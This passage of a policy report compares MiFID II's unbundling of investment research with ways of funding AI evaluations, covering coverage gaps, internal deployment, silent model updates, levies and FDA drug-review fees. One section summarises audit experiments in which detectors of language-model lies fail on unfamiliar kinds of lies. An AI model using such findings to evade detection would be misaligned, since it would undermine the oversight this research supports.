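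Guo and Mota think that analysts with worse records were more likely to drop out and that those who stayed became more accurate. Fang and colleagues measured only the improvement among those who stayed, by following analysts who covered the same company before and after the rule. They used more than 156,000 forecasts, a third of them for European companies. Before the rule, the European forecasts missed by an average of 24 per cent of actual earnings. The error then fell by about 3 percentage points relative to forecasts for North American companies. The unadjusted fall in Europe was only about 1 point, so most of the estimated gain depends on the comparison with North America and on adjustments for differences between analysts and companies.

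Share prices also reacted more strongly to analysts' recommendations. Before the rule, a recommendation on a European company moved its share price by an average of about 2.8 per cent over two days. Afterwards, the average move was about 0.3 percentage points larger. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that each recommendation might have mattered more because investors had fewer of them, but they doubt that this explains the whole increase, since forecasts also became more accurate. However, the increase was no longer statistically significant when they compared only closely matched observations.

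Forecasts for small companies do not seem to have become less accurate relative to those for large ones. ESMA's Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group (2025) reviewed the academic studies for the EU's markets regulator in *SMSG advice to ESMA on its Consultation Paper Draft Technical Advice* and cited two that found no such decline.

Columbia Business School's summary of Guo and Mota's work attributes the improvement to competition, as managers became choosier and analysts had to sell their work on its merits. This worked partly because clients can check an earnings forecast within months. Competition might do less to improve AI evaluations of rare dangers, because nobody can check those evaluations so soon.

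### Which analysts left

Researchers disagree about which analysts left. Besides Guo and Mota's finding, according to IR Magazine, an early draft by Fang and colleagues found that analysts who stopped covering stocks had less experience and poorer track records. But the 2023 version of Lang and colleagues' paper found that accurate, experienced and senior analysts were more likely to leave brokers and join fund managers.

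Both the best and the worst analysts may have left, because fund managers stopped paying for the weakest research and hired some of the people who wrote the strongest. The studies may also count different people, because an analyst who stops covering one company hasn't necessarily left the profession.

A French review was more pessimistic about quality. According to *Reviving research in the wake of MiFID II* (AMF, 2020), France's markets regulator, the AMF, assigned the review to Jacqueline Eli-Namer, a member of its board, and Thierry Giami, president of the French Society of Financial Analysts. They interviewed about forty participants in the financial sector. *Payments for Research* (Land, 2020) summarises their findings: the number of analysts fell by an estimated 12 per cent between the end of 2017 and June 2019, while the number of stocks per analyst rose by 11 per cent. If both figures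 describe the same firms, total coverage fell by only about 2 per cent.

People in the industry told the review that reports had become shorter, less substantial and more neutral, and that analysts were less experienced on average ("juniorisation"). These impressions deserve some caution, because Giami represents analysts and the AMF had argued against the rule before it took effect. The evidence that workloads grew is stronger. In Fang and colleagues' European data, the average number of companies per analyst rose from 12.7 to 14.0, or about 10 per cent. In their 2019 draft, Lang and colleagues found a fall, but they counted only companies for which an analyst made quarterly forecasts.

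*MiFID II and the unbundling of analyst research from trading execution* (Lourie, Shanthikumar and Yoo, 2023) found that, before the rule, analysts issued more frequent, more optimistic and more accurate forecasts for stocks that brought their broker a lot of trading. After the rule, European analysts were less likely than American ones to do this. Investors in those stocks may have received fewer and less accurate forecasts as a result. But the rule's supporters wanted to stop brokers from using research to win trades, and the reduced optimism about these stocks suggests that it worked.

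These results can all be true because an average can improve while some stocks and clients lose out. A broker might move an analyst's time from the stocks it trades most to those that clients will pay to read about. Fang and colleagues' accuracy test also leaves out veterans who quit and the juniors who replaced them, since neither group covered the same company in both periods. Their finding that the remaining analysts improved therefore doesn't show whether fund managers whose analysts left now get better or worse research.

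The rule may also have given analysts a new reason to be optimistic. In their 2019 draft, Lang and colleagues found that analysts recommended buying more often and set earnings forecasts that companies could easily beat. Both please a company's executives, who can give an analyst access that clients value. This finding is less certain than the gain in accuracy, and the summary of the 2023 version omits it. AI evaluators that depend on a developer for access have a similar incentive.

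### Private research, company events and sponsored research

Fund managers' own analysts took over some of the work brokers had done. Fang and colleagues looked for these analysts in transcripts of companies' annual results calls. The number of them on European calls roughly doubled relative to North American calls, but from only about two for every hundred companies. Those who took part also each asked roughly one more question.

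Anyone can read the answers in the transcripts, but small investors can't use a fund manager's private research, and companies can't use it to attract new shareholders. When a good analyst moves from a broker to a fund manager, the public loses the analyst's reports, even though the skill stays in the market. Evaluations paid for by insurers or large customers could easily have the same drawback if the buyers kept the findings private.

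Lang and colleagues found that companies also held more frequent, forward-looking and informative events for investors, especially if they had lost a lot of analyst coverage. These events give investors more facts, but executives choose which ones to emphasise. Analysts who attend can challenge the executives, but fewer people are there to do that when a company has lost all its analysts.

Some companies instead pay a broker or research firm to write about them, which is called sponsored research. This research is usually free to read, and it can cover companies that no fund manager would pay to read about. AMAFI's *Rules on Payment for Research and Execution Services* (2025) says that France had 300 active sponsored research contracts in June 2025, covering about 220 companies, or nearly a third of the smaller companies listed in Paris. AMAFI represents French brokers and banks, which can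 sell such research, so it has a commercial interest in promoting it.

In sponsored research, the company being analysed again pays, as issuers do for credit ratings, and it also chooses the analyst. Land notes that some research firms had refused to do sponsored research because they feared for their independence, but were reconsidering by 2020. Unbundling reduced the influence of trading on research but pushed some companies towards sponsored research, which has its own conflict of interest.

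The EU has responded with a code of conduct for sponsored research, which applies from 7 September 2026, according to AMAFI. The underlying directive calls for standards of independence and objectivity, and for procedures to identify, prevent and disclose conflicts of interest. Research providers may label a report "issuer-sponsored research" only if they follow the code. Otherwise, they must label it as marketing. Readers will know who paid and can be more sceptical, but the company still chooses its research provider. The evidence from Italian auditors suggests that this choice is a large part of the problem.

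### Share trading and fund investors

Less public research could make shares harder to trade. Researchers often measure this by the bid-ask spread, the difference between the prices at which an investor can buy and sell a share. Traders who know less about a company tend to demand a wider spread to protect themselves against someone who knows more.

Fang and colleagues found that spreads on European shares widened relative to North American shares after the rule. They warn against drawing strong conclusions, because MiFID II also changed the rules on reporting trades and on high-frequency trading. In a 2019 draft, Lang and colleagues also found wider spreads, and found that more of the news about a company's earnings reached investors only when the company announced them. Each forecast had become more informative, but not enough to make up for there being fewer forecasts.

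Other researchers are less worried. ESMA's Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group notes that Guo and Mota found no significant change in liquidity (how easily investors can trade), and that another study found an improvement for large companies. It also cites Li and colleagues, who found that European share prices moved together less after the rule, especially for companies that had lost analysts, which they take as a sign that prices contained more information about individual companies. The studies cover different periods and companies, and none can fully separate the effects of the payment rule from those of the rest of MiFID II, so the effect on liquidity remains uncertain.

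According to the Stakeholder Group's review, Fröberg and Halling found no significant improvement in funds' returns after costs, even though many managers had begun paying for research from their own profits, which should have benefited fund investors most directly. Some funds cut their trading commissions and others raised them, with no clear net effect. Funds whose holdings differed most from the market index became more expensive, possibly because managers moved research costs into other charges.

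Part of the cost may have moved to the United States. Evans and colleagues compared American funds with European "twins" that had the same managers and investment style. The American funds' bundled commissions rose after the rule, while the twins' management fees and trading stayed about the same. American investors may therefore have paid for research that also helped European investors. Evans and colleagues estimate that American management fees would be 10 per cent higher if managers there had to pay cash for research, which suggests investors would still bear part of the cost. They also found it hard to isolate the effect on funds' returns.

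The lack of a measurable gain in returns is weak evidence that investors saved nothing. In the earlier invented example, research cost an investor 0.05 per cent of their money a year. Fund returns often vary by several percentage points from one year to the next, so a study could easily miss a saving that small.

### Exceptions, then a reversal

The EU made its first large exception to the rule in 2021, as part of a package to help markets recover from COVID-19. Fund managers could again pay for research and trades together if the research covered companies whose market value, based on year-end share prices, had not exceeded €1 billion in the previous 36 months. Legislators hoped this would encourage research on small and medium-sized companies.

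Few managers used the exception, because most found it simpler to pay separately for all research. Using it would have required one billing system for research on smaller companies and another for all other research, even when both came from the same broker. Companies also moved across the threshold as their share prices changed. A company that ended one year at €1.1 billion would stop qualifying, even if its value fell back soon afterwards.

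British regulators had defended the original rule. The TRADE quotes Andrew Bailey, the former head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), as saying that the evidence on smaller companies was "so far, inconclusive" and that the rules were already having a positive effect. In response, the AMF review said that Britain's corporate brokers had protected its smaller companies and that France was more exposed. This fits the finding that companies on London's AIM kept their analysts better than others did.

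The British government nonetheless asked the lawyer Rachel Kent to review investment research, and in July 2023 she recommended giving managers more choice in how they pay for it. The FCA gave managers that choice in July 2024 for portfolios they run for a single client, such as a pension scheme, and in May 2025 for pooled funds, which combine many investors' money.

In November 2024 the EU abolished the €1 billion limit on its 2021 exception. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) .../... amending Delegated Directive (EU) 2017/593* (2026) adds the detailed rules, which apply from 6 June 2026. Managers may now choose joint or separate payment for research on any company. They must tell clients which they use and assess each year the quality of the research and whether it helps them make better decisions. If it doesn't, they must act, for example by asking for better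 work or changing provider.

The Commission gives two main reasons for the change. The decline in research did not slow after 2021, and the paperwork for separate payments had led some firms to stop providing or using research, particularly on smaller companies. It wants more research on those companies so that investors notice them and they can raise money more easily.

The EU officially published the detailed rules for the change on 2 June, four days before they were due to apply, according to McCann FitzGerald's *The Long and Winding Road (Back) to Bundling* (2026). They did not enter into force until 22 June, and Ireland had not yet written them into its own law.

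### Objections from investors and brokers

Investors' representatives and French brokers both criticised the reversal. BETTER FINANCE, which represents individual investors across Europe, warned in its *Feedback on the Draft Delegated Directive amending MiFID II* (2025) that these investors could pay for research through higher trading fees without knowing it, while smaller companies might still gain no coverage. It wanted managers who pay for research and trading jointly to give clients an estimated split between the two, because investors otherwise can't easily compare them with managers who pay separately. It also feared that large brokers, which can combine both services, would squeeze out independent research firms.

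AMAFI's doubts are more surprising, because its members would receive the joint payments. It argues that investors who haven't seen a charge for research in years will resist paying one again. Reopening negotiations could also push prices even lower, which would hurt the small firms that often provide the only research on small companies.

AMAFI also worries about who will handle the money. Managers often make joint payments through a commission sharing agreement, in which the manager pays a broker a single commission and the broker passes part of it to other research providers. It says that even the rules on separate research accounts are so complicated that some brokers have offered to run the accounts for managers. A broker that does this is well placed to win the manager's trades too, so smaller brokers could lose the trading income that helps pay for their research.

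AMAFI would rather encourage sponsored research, so it has a reason to play down the alternative. But its argument that the new system could favour a few large brokers doesn't depend on that preference, and BETTER FINANCE, which represents investors rather than financial firms, reached a similar conclusion.

### Slow take-up

Few managers had changed how they paid for research by the spring of 2026. Substantive Research's *New Survey Shows US Investment Research Budgets Recover Post-MiFID II* (2026), published in April, covered 50 of the largest asset managers. Substantive Research's chief executive said that a few small European firms had switched to commission sharing agreements, and expected larger firms to follow later in the year. Managers still worried about how clients would react to paying for research again.

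The shift to client-funded research has been slower than expected. Substantive Research's *Buy Side Survey Confirms That UK/EU Regulators Were Right To Soften MiFID* (2025) cites a July 2025 survey in which 87 per cent of respondents predicted that clients would fund at least half of all research budgets within two years. In November 2025, the company expected the shift to begin in the second quarter of 2026. By April 2026, it had pushed that forecast back to the second half of the year.

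Asset managers' research budgets in Europe have barely recovered. Research spending worldwide grew by about 1 per cent in 2025, and American firms accounted for all of the growth. Among managers with more than $150 billion to invest, the average American firm spent $8.6 million more a year on research than the average British or EU firm. Independent research firms still receive only 9 per cent of budgets, although spending on them has risen by 29 per cent since 2022.

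Substantive Research sells data on research and its prices, so it would probably benefit if managers spent more. The managers it surveyed also have an interest in joint payment, which would let them pass the cost of research to their clients. In the November survey, which did not ask clients, 80 per cent agreed that clients would "reap the rewards" if slightly larger budgets had a "leveraged effect on performance". That statement is hard to disagree with because it assumes larger budgets improve performance, so the result doesn't show that they do.

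The budget figures are more useful than the opinions, but they don't show that European managers spend too little on research. American managers can charge research to their clients through commissions, so they may buy more than they need, as European managers seem to have done before 2018.

### Why the reversal doesn't prove that unbundling failed

When their priorities change, governments can abandon a rule that achieved its purpose. Lourie and colleagues conclude that unbundling was at least partly successful in separating research from trading. ESMA's Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group also credited the rule with improving research quality and reducing conflicts of interest, three months after the EU had decided to relax it. By the time of that decision, legislators had become more concerned about helping smaller companies raise money.

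The rule may have hurt those companies, but the evidence on their coverage is disputed, and the rule was not the only cause of falling coverage in Europe. Research kept declining after the 2021 exception, but so few managers used the exception that its failure is weak evidence about joint payment. Wider use might have slowed the decline, or the other causes might have been too strong for any payment rule to overcome.

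American law also created pressure for change. Fang and colleagues explain that US brokers who accept cash for research must register as investment advisers, which brings more regulation. American regulators gave brokers with European clients temporary relief, but it expired in July 2023, the month Kent's review appeared. Joint payment makes it easier for European managers to buy American research, whatever effect unbundling had on quality.

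The new rules still let managers pay for research separately and still require all of them to assess the research they use. If most keep paying separately, that won't prove the method is better, because switching is expensive and clients may object. Better evidence could come from comparing companies whose main investors switch early with similar companies whose investors don't. If the first group gains analysts and the second doesn't, separate payment was probably reducing analyst coverage.

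## Which AI developers and risks would go untested under each arrangement

A change in who pays for AI evaluation could leave some developers and risks untested. When European fund managers had to pay for investment research themselves, they bought less of it, and analysts covered fewer companies. Few people pay for a test that mainly benefits someone else, so which developers and risks go untested depends on who pays.

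### How far the comparison with investment research goes

The two markets have similar parts, though none of them matches exactly.

| Investment research | AI evaluation | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Fund manager | Business customer | A fund manager can avoid a company that nobody has researched, but an untested model can harm people who never use it |
| Broker | Evaluator | Brokers also sold trading, while many evaluators have nothing else to sell |
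| Listed company | Frontier developer | A listed company must publish audited accounts, while a developer decides most of what it reveals |
| Trading commissions | Grants and free credits | Fund managers' clients paid the commissions, while donors pay the grants and developers supply the credits |

Trading commissions covered the cost of investment research that many fund managers would not have bought separately. Similarly, grants and credits now cover the cost of AI evaluations that a bank choosing a model can read for free. If those grants and credits ended and customers had to pay, evaluators would learn which tests customers valued and would probably stop running the others.

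The markets differ greatly in size. Fang and colleagues followed more than 3,000 European companies through the first year of the rule, but the world has only a handful of frontier developers. With so few developers, each gap in testing is more serious, but full coverage is affordable. If nine leading developers each release a model every two months, running just one kind of test on every release, at $400,000 per evaluation, would cost $21.6 million a year.

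Evaluators also need more access than financial analysts, who can write a useful report from a company's published accounts. An evaluator can learn something from the public version of a model, but not how the model behaves without safeguards or how the developer monitors its agents, and more money from customers would not provide access to either.

### A test that nobody buys

Suppose a model has 200 business customers, and a $400,000 security evaluation would save each of them $5,000 in expected losses. None of them would buy the evaluation alone, but it would save them $1 million in total. If they split the cost, each would pay $2,000 and be $3,000 better off, but each would do better still by letting the other 199 pay.

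A smaller developer's model has 40 customers. Evaluating it costs just as much, because the work depends on the model, not on how many people use it. The evaluation is worth only $200,000 to the customers combined, so they wouldn't buy it even if they cooperated perfectly.

Now suppose criminals could use either model to attack businesses that are not customers. If the developer fixes what the evaluator finds, those businesses avoid $600,000 of expected damage. The figure is the same for both models because a criminal needs only one account.

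| | Model with 200 customers | Model with 40 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the evaluation | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Benefit to all customers | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Benefit to outsiders | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Total benefit | $1.6 million | $800,000 |
| Would one customer buy it? | No | No |
| Would the customers buy it together? | Yes | No |
| Would an insurer liable for half the damage to outsiders buy it? | No, because it would save only $300,000 | No, because it would save only $300,000 |
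| Would a levy or public body that counted everyone's losses buy it? | Yes | Yes |

The smaller developer might buy the evaluation itself. It could charge its customers up to $200,000 more for a safer product and avoid $300,000 in liability or insurance premiums, a total gain of $500,000. But if victims couldn't prove which model the criminals had used, the gain would fall to $200,000 and the developer would skip the test. The developer would also skip the test if customers didn't trust a report it had commissioned.

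A levy or public funding pays for both tests if whoever spends the money counts the harm to outsiders. Either arrangement could also pay for tests that cost more than they are worth. For example, if the damage to outsiders were only $100,000, testing the smaller model would cost $400,000 and bring $300,000 of benefit.

### Developers without outside testing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared nine developers' flagship models, using evidence up to 3 June. It describes outside testing before release for models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned none. The institute found no reports of outside testing for models from xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek or the French company Mistral.

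Those last four developers did not answer the institute's survey, so they may have arranged tests without publicising them. Cost can't be the main reason for every gap, since xAI and Alibaba could easily afford an evaluation.

The four developers with outside testing also had gaps in what was tested. The institute found no independent review of any developer's own dangerous-capability evaluations, and no trials measuring how much the flagship models help people cause harm. The outside tests it lists for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 covered hacking and alignment, but not biology.

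Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have all released open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed models on prominent benchmarks. According to the report, users can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models, and developers can't recall a model once they have released its weights. A test after release can therefore warn people about an open-weight model but can't lead to its withdrawal.

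Even a good test before release covers only the original model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card stating that the results apply only to one release, and that anyone who retrains the model must evaluate it again. Few people who adapt a free model for their own use will spend $400,000 on another evaluation. Brundage and colleagues' plan for better auditing also leaves these models out, because it is limited to closed-weight models, and it doesn't cover companies that only deploy models built by others.

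### Internal models and later updates

Developers can use a model internally for months before they sell it, or never sell it at all. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this can be riskier than public use. Staff may work with versions that comply with any request and let a model change the company's code or start training runs. Customers, journalists and outside researchers don't see a model that is only used internally, so they can't report problems with it.

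The law covers internal use unevenly. Kwon and Casper found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require quarterly summaries of internal use, but neither specifies which changes to a system require disclosure between reports. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators demand code and model weights, but regulators would first have to know which company to investigate. Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably covers some internal use, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats this as an open question.

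Outside tests often come too late to cover the period when a developer is using a model internally. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after OpenAI's staff had been using it widely. Outside tests of Meta's Muse Spark finished before broad internal use, so the delay is avoidable. Some risks also depend on a company's live systems, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that these can be difficult or impossible to assess from material the developer could safely share.

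Models also change after release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) checked the public documents of nine developers that sell access to models through an API, which lets other software use them. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model on sale was the one tested. Only Anthropic named an exact version, and some of its published results came from other versions. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while changing the underlying model through ten documented releases.

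This doesn't show that any developer swapped a safe model for a dangerous one. One person also did all the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. But an evaluation is less useful if nobody can tell whether it still applies. Verification is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate gives each model version a code calculated from its contents, which an evaluator can use to check that nothing has changed.

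Contracts can also discourage outsiders from testing models. Six of the nine developers had terms that restricted benchmarking or the use of their models to build competing products. Only Cohere's terms explicitly mentioned benchmarking, so the other five might never enforce theirs against a safety researcher. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns, but OpenAI is a competitor rather than an independent evaluator.

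### Social harms

Developers' reports give less attention to social harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, than to capabilities. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

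The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Reuel and colleagues found the outside evaluations by searching for work on these topics and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. Those sources were almost certain to contain some detail, while a developer's report scored zero on any topic it left out. The scores also measure how fully a source describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was.

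The gaps within developers' reports are better evidence. Only 15 of the 186 reports (about 8 per cent) mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators. Reporting on environmental impact fell after the third quarter of 2023, which suggests developers could provide this information but stopped doing so as often. In interviews, one person at a for-profit developer said evaluations often run only if they help sell the product or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". Another said companies avoid reporting on their environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

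Outside researchers can fill only some of these gaps. They can measure bias by prompting a public model, but they need the developer to disclose how much energy it used or what it paid its moderators. They also mostly study popular American and Chinese models. Reuel and colleagues say they chose models partly for their visibility, which may partly explain this pattern.

Some languages also get little attention. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which government institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. If the other institutes lost interest in Kiswahili, Kenya might not be able to repeat the tests alone.

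### How much testing is enough

Money can close some of these gaps without the developer's help, but others require access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this trade-off in three simulated audits, each with a small neural network trained to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the model's inner workings the auditor could access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was (their measure of computing power).

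In the first audit, the network estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, measured as the gap between its average predictions for each. The researchers used 1,650 small models with known gaps. For larger auditing networks, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers, which anyone can see with enough queries.

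In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different question. Access mattered most here. An auditor that saw only the final answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Auditors were more accurate when they saw more of the model's internal calculations, but making more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

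The third audit tried to detect lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers scored accuracy so that 0.5 meant guessing and 1 meant perfect detection:

| What the auditor had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, with no view of the model's internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts and one internal layer | 0.92 |
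| 3,000 transcripts and one internal layer | 0.98 |

Auditors with one layer and 100 transcripts therefore did slightly better than those with 30 times as many transcripts alone. More layers added almost nothing on average. But the auditors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra training data often lowered it further. An evaluator could buy a very large test and still miss a new kind of deception.

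These numbers don't show what testing a frontier model would cost, because the first two audits used tiny models and the third used only one benchmark of lies. Goyal and colleagues also didn't measure staff costs, which can be much higher than computing costs. But the results suggest that a funder could pay for many fairness tests without special access, while detecting a dishonest developer may be impossible without it. Anyone can see the internal layers of open-weight models, so the main obstacle to testing them is funding.

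### What each arrangement tends to leave out

If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, the largest gap is developers that don't want testing. Risks that don't affect sales also get little testing, as do small developers that can't pass the cost on to their customers. The arrangement could work better for internal models, because a willing developer can give evaluators access before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do this, but they already had more outside testing than most of their competitors.

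A levy can fund tests of a developer that would never hire an evaluator. Which developers and risks it leaves untested depends on the law that creates it and the people who spend the money. Kalkar and colleagues warn that many American laws and bills on independent verification focus on frontier developers and catastrophic risks. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A fund with that remit would pay to test whether a model could help make a pathogen, but not whether an employer's hiring software unfairly rejected disabled applicants.

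Connecticut's pilot scheme, enacted in May 2026, has a wider remit. It lets the state approve up to five verification organisations to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Participation is voluntary, so the scheme will still miss companies that don't want their systems assessed.

Public funding favours the risks that the government considers urgent, which at present are mostly risks to national security. Hatheway makes this complaint about the American testing centre. Politics could make some subjects especially hard to fund. An employee of one developer told Reuel and colleagues that their company plays down bias "given the current political climate", and a government agency is more exposed to that pressure than a company is. Even when a government tests a model, customers may not learn what it found. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some government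 testers prefer not to publish their full findings.

When customers pay, models with few customers, models used only inside the company, and harm to people who aren't customers would go untested. Open-weight models are a particular problem because many of their users never deal with the developer and can't easily share the cost of a test. Insurers have a reason to test for some harm to outsiders, but only if the developer is liable for it and has a policy that covers it.

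Customers are more likely than the other payers to buy tests of ordinary reliability where people use AI. But they may still need the developer's help. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for the data, the agency couldn't provide it completely or on time, which hindered later audits.

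### A legal duty to be tested

A law can require an evaluation no matter who pays for it, which would be the most direct way to deal with unwilling developers. But according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Illinois's SB 315, the yearly auditor will check whether a large developer has met the law's requirements for the developer's own safety framework. This differs from a duty to test the model for a list of dangers, so a developer whose framework omits a risk could pass the audit without anyone having tested for that risk.

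Laws like this usually apply only to the largest developers. The federal FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments twice a year, but only for very large developers. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's SB 53, treats the choice of which companies the law should cover as one the state has yet to make. A threshold based only on company size would miss a small company with an unusually dangerous model, so lawmakers should also include models that reach a certain level of capability. To cover internal models, the assessment requirement would have to begin when staff start using a model for real work, not when the developer puts it on sale.

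Repeating every test after every update would be wasteful, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers. A large change in a model's abilities or in how often it refuses requests would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in its behaviour would require the developer to update its documents. A change to surrounding parts, such as safety filters or the tools a model can use, would require disclosure. If only two of a model's 12 updates in a year required a full re-evaluation, full evaluations would cost $800,000 instead of $4.8 million. Developers might tune their models to look unchanged on known questions, so evaluators would need to keep some questions secret.

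Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for researchers who benchmark models in good faith. Such protection would be one of the cheapest remedies, and would help most with fairness tests and other evaluations that need many queries but little inside access.

### Money for unpopular risks

A fund could set aside a fixed share for subjects that its main contributors and managers neglect. The protected reserve that Kalkar and colleagues propose wouldn't do this by itself, because it pays for repeat tests, incidents and checks on repairs. Setting aside 15 per cent of a $60 million levy for neglected risks would provide $9 million, enough for 22 evaluations at $400,000 each.

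Someone would still have to decide which risks were neglected and which were unimportant. The fund could publish a yearly list of developers and risks that had no recent outside test, and let researchers and affected groups argue for additions. It should not try to fill every gap, since some tests would cost more than the harm they could prevent.

Some of the money should go to developing evaluation methods. Reuel and colleagues found that there are no reliable ways to measure privacy or the treatment of data workers, so paying for more evaluations of these now might produce many weak reports. Bias evaluations are more ready for funding because researchers can already test for bias from outside.

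### Help for small developers

A small developer that can't afford an evaluation should get funding for one, because exempting it from a levy saves it money but doesn't pay for a test. In the customer example, a $200,000 subsidy would be enough to get the smaller model tested if its customers paid the other $200,000. The customers may not cooperate, so the fund should be ready to pay the full $400,000, which is still less than the $600,000 benefit to outsiders.

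Screening could reduce the cost of testing. Suppose a basic test costs $20,000, a full evaluation costs $400,000, and one in ten small developers has a model that needs the full evaluation. Screening ten developers and fully testing one would cost $600,000, compared with $4 million for fully testing all ten. But a basic test can miss abilities that a skilled attacker could bring out, especially in an open-weight model that anyone can retrain. The fund would need to set a low threshold for requiring the full evaluation, and fully test a few randomly chosen models that passed screening to estimate how much it missed.

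Subsidies could also encourage a large company to move a risky project into a small subsidiary. To prevent this, the fund could look at the revenue and computing power of the whole corporate group when deciding who qualifies.

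## Who gains control over the evaluators under each arrangement

A developer that can't choose its evaluator loses what is probably its strongest means of biasing findings. It can still influence the evaluator in other ways, and whoever chooses instead gains influence too. People have proposed funding AI evaluation through fees, public bodies, donations and trusts. All of these have precedents, most of which have had trouble with this kind of influence.

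### Influence without the power to choose

Suppose a law creates a $60 million levy and an independent body assigns evaluators to developers. The developers could still influence the evaluators in at least six ways:

- They persuade legislators to cut the levy to $20 million. At $400,000 each, the fund can then buy 50 evaluations a year instead of 150.
- They win a rule that evaluators must report within three weeks, so that testing doesn't delay releases.
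- They get two of their former executives appointed to the assigning body's board.
- One developer takes ten days to give the evaluator access to its model, which leaves 11 days for the work.
- Another developer hires the evaluator's best tester at three times the salary, and the tester's colleagues start hoping for similar offers.
- The evaluators and the developers' staff move in the same circles and agree about which risks matter, so nobody tests for the others.

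All of this could be legal, and some of it could be innocent, because access to an unreleased model takes time to arrange and former employees of developers often make good evaluators. Governments and donors can use most of the same methods. A government that dislikes an evaluator's findings can cut the evaluator's budget or appoint a more obedient director.

### Drug-review fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines for sale, has charged companies fees for drug reviews since 1992. According to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, the agency spent $1.36 billion from fees and $399 million of public money on these reviews in the 2025 financial year. Industry paid about 77 per cent of the cost.

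The fees have some sensible protections. The agency pools them, so no company pays for its own review, and a company owes the application fee when it applies, whatever the agency decides. Annual fees on approved drugs raise 80 per cent of the money, but extra approvals should mostly lower the fee per drug rather than increase the agency's income, because the agency sets the fees each year to reach a total fixed in advance. The law also requires a minimum level of public spending, to prevent fees from replacing public money entirely.

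Industry has more influence over the terms of the reviews. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* explains that the FDA and industry negotiate performance goals before each renewal. The agency then promises specific review times in a "commitment letter", according to the American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement*. The public can comment, and Congress makes the final decision. But the agency will lose its power to collect the fees if Congress doesn't renew them by 30 September 2027, according to the biotechnology industry's association, BIO (2026). It could then lose three-quarters of its money for drug reviews, which puts it in a weak position to refuse what the companies want.

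They have wanted speed most, and this may have made some approvals less safe. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that approvals clustered just before the agency's deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later carrying the agency's strongest warning. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* lists the painkiller Vioxx among these last-minute approvals. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

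So few drugs are withdrawn that the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8 for the odds ratio of withdrawal. The FDA also disputed the study. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the agency's records of approval times differed from the researchers', and that its head of drug evaluation, Janet Woodcock, said it would never approve a drug before it was ready. The researchers rechecked their figures and stood by them. Another possible explanation for the effect is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them are still waiting when the deadline approaches.

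Supporters of the fees reply that slow reviews also hurt patients. Before 1992 the agency had long backlogs, and Kish, an agency official, says in *PDUFA Background and Reauthorization Process* that the fees paid for more reviewers to clear them. BIO, whose members benefit from fast approvals, credits the fees with largely ending the "drug lag", in which Americans waited longer than others for new medicines.

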